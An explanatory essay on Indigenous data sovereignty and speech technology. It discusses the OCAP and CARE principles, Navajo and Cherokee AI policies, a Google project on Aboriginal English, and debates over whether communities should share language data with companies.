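Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them, including recordings of their languages. Governing's *The Protection That Tribal Nations' Data Needs* (2026) applies it to how others collect, store, interpret, share and use such data. In 1998, First Nations in Canada developed an early version, a set of four principles called OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession).

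Possession is on that list because of the history of recording in Indigenous communities. In 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded Passamaquoddy songs and stories, some of them sacred, on wax cylinders, and the community had no access to them for nearly a century. In late 2024 the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sued an educational company, alleging that it had kept and profited from recordings of Lakota elders, then asked for payment when the tribe wanted the materials.

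The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under the principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from their data and decide how others use it. Anyone working with the data has a responsibility to show how that work supports the people it came from, and should put their rights and wellbeing first at every stage.

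CARE was a response to the FAIR principles, under which scientists try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Ten hours of labelled Navajo speech, free to download from a public website, could meet every FAIR principle. But if nobody had asked the speakers or the Navajo Nation, the recordings would fail CARE's principle of authority to control, even if they were useful. The alliance meant CARE to complement FAIR, so a community may still choose to publish its data.

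The principles do not identify who holds the "authority to control." The Logic reports that Kwak'wala stories pass down through family lines, so a band council's permission might not be enough for a story that belongs to one family. A Navajo speaker might also want to give her voice to a company that the Nation had refused, and the principles do not settle whose decision counts.

### Navajo and Cherokee rules

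The Navajo Nation's Human Research Review Board reviews studies involving people on the Nation's land, and the Nation's rules treat it as the owner of the data. A university that recorded Navajo elders there would normally need the board's approval. A company recording volunteers for a product might argue that it was not doing research. The rules also may not cover recordings of Navajo speakers in Phoenix or Albuquerque, who live outside the Nation's territory.

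Rules on AI are newer. In July 2026, the Navajo Nation Council posted a bill, sponsored by delegate Andy Nez, to adopt an artificial intelligence policy statement and set up a working group. The bill was on a committee agenda for August 13 (Navajo Nation Council, 2026). A November bill listed in the Council's *Legislation 2026* (2026) would appoint a Council member to the group under a numbered committee resolution, so the committee had evidently adopted the statement, and the group still had seats to fill.

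The law that made Navajo the Nation's official language provides for the Nation to use, teach and fund it, according to Intertribal Life's *Dine bizaad becomes official language of Navajo Nation* (2025). This funding could pay for recordings that the Nation would own from the start. The president's office already publishes a monthly story in Navajo with audio by fluent speakers.

The Cherokee Nation's AI policy, which its chief signed in August 2025, is more specific and requires fluent speakers to review and approve any use of AI involving the Cherokee language (Norman, 2025, *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy*). This resembles Te Hiku's practice of letting language specialists stop a release. But the policy covers only the tribe's own departments, so it does not prevent an outside company from selling a chatbot that writes bad Cherokee.

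### Google and Aboriginal English

Communities that lack engineers or money may have to work with a large company. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025), by Ben Hutchinson of Google with Celeste Rodríguez Louro, Glenys Collard and Ned Cooper, describes such a project. Aboriginal English is a group of varieties that arose after colonizers forced English on Aboriginal people. Speech technology works less well for its speakers, as it does for speakers of Native American English.

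Hutchinson and colleagues ask whether speech technology can help these speakers, what the risks are, and how the community can take part throughout. They conclude that it can help if developers work in culturally safe ways and give Aboriginal people a meaningful part. One of the researchers, Collard, is Nyungar, from the south-west of Australia.

A project like this still carries risks once the recognizer works. The recognizer could make Aboriginal callers easier to monitor, as in the prison example. Recordings good enough for recognition might also be used to train a synthetic voice that outsiders could use to pass as Aboriginal. Speakers' participation can reduce such risks during a project, but they also need a say over later uses, and Google decides what goes into its products.

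The paper is also the project team's account of its own work. It makes a good case that a large company can work more carefully than by copying speech from the web. It cannot show how the company would act if the community and the product team wanted different things, as when the preferences of Te Hiku's language specialists conflicted with its error rate.

### Staying out

Some Indigenous technologists want their languages in every new device. Running Wolf hopes that Indigenous voices will be part of virtual and augmented reality. In *Who Owns the Future?* (Tukaki, 2026), the Māori technology leader Dan Te Whenua Walker argues that Indigenous communities should help shape AI instead of only using it. On this view, a language used only with elders and in schoolbooks will seem old-fashioned to the children who have to carry it on.

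Others would rather keep their language out of products that outsiders own. Boyer warns that people who correct a chatbot's Anishinaabemowin are "giving away sacred information" to companies that do not have their interests at heart. *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) reports similar warnings from Māori experts who want stronger protections. *AI threat goes beyond just misuse of data* (Hughes, 2026) notes that tribes' new AI policies deal largely with intellectual property and privacy.

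Sacred and restricted speech is the hardest case for any open system. Jared Coleman, a computer scientist who is building a translator for Owens Valley Paiute, points out that his tribe tells certain stories only in winter. A community's own app could check the date before playing one, but once the story is in a company's training data, nobody can restrict it to winter. This is a reason to withhold the stories, but not necessarily everyday words, such as those for setting a timer or calling a clinic, which a community could record separately.

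The objection about losing control also applies to everyday speech. Whatever sentences a Navajo recognizer was trained on, the company that owns it can raise the price, stop supporting the language or sell the software to the police. Boyer's robots avoid these risks because they do very little. Te Hiku avoids them by running its own system, which requires a staff of specialists that most communities do not have.

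Refusing to give companies language data also doesn't stop inaccurate AI-generated versions of a language from spreading. In 2024 the Montreal Gazette reported that Amazon was selling AI-generated guides to Abenaki that contained words not found in any Abenaki dialect. Jacqueline Brixey, who built a Choctaw chatbot, finds ChatGPT's Choctaw ungrammatical. Better data might fix such mistakes, but the community would have to give the companies more of its language. A community that refuses has to correct the errors another way, such as by getting sellers to remove inaccurate books.

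### Bird's argument and the replies

Steven Bird, a linguist who works with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, distinguishes three kinds of language in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (2022): standardized languages, contact languages such as creoles, and local languages, which people mainly speak with others they know. He thinks much of this debate is misguided because technologists tend to rank languages by how much data they have and assume that those with the least need what English has.

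Speakers of a local language usually also know a more widely spoken one, which they use for writing and for dealing with institutions, so they may not want to dictate emails in the local language. A standard speech recognizer would then solve a problem they do not have, and building one would first require a fixed spelling and many hours of transcripts. Bird warned in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020) that treating Indigenous languages as data to collect can push aside the people with authority over those languages.

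Bird's alternative for recordings is sparse transcription, in which people start by transcribing the words they recognize rather than every sound from beginning to end. Software searches the audio for other places where those words seem to occur, and a speaker confirms or rejects each match. The transcript grows with each round. Someone looking for stories about a particular river could find them long before the transcript was complete, and speakers who do not write could help by listening.

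Zhang, Frey and Bansal (2022), in *How can NLP Help Revitalize Endangered Languages?*, accept much of this. They cite Bird, want researchers to learn what a community needs before proposing tools, and warn against a "number game" over dataset size. But they also argue that leaving a language out of technology speeds its decline, because people encounter it less often and so produce less in it. Frey, a citizen of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians who teaches the language, gives a historical example. When banks, post offices and shops in Cherokee communities came under outside control, their staff no longer spoke Cherokee, and by about the 1950s children were growing up with only English at home. Automated phone lines could continue this shift to English.

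In their Cherokee study, Zhang and colleagues also favour sharing resources and models openly, because so few people work on the language that each needs the others' materials. Te Hiku would see a danger in open sharing. Cherokee has only about 2,000 fluent first-language speakers, so duplicated work or a single careless release could do a lot of harm.

Te Hiku partly answers Bird's argument, because a community chose standard speech recognition for its own purpose. But Māori has official status, a settled spelling and a broadcasting archive, so it is much closer to a standardized language than the ones Bird has in mind. Navajo is between them, since it has an established spelling but many fluent elders do not write it. Elders who speak little English lack the more widely spoken language that Bird's argument assumes they can fall back on, so a phone line in Navajo would meet an immediate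 need. Software that could find a grandfather's name in old recordings might better serve a family searching for his voice.
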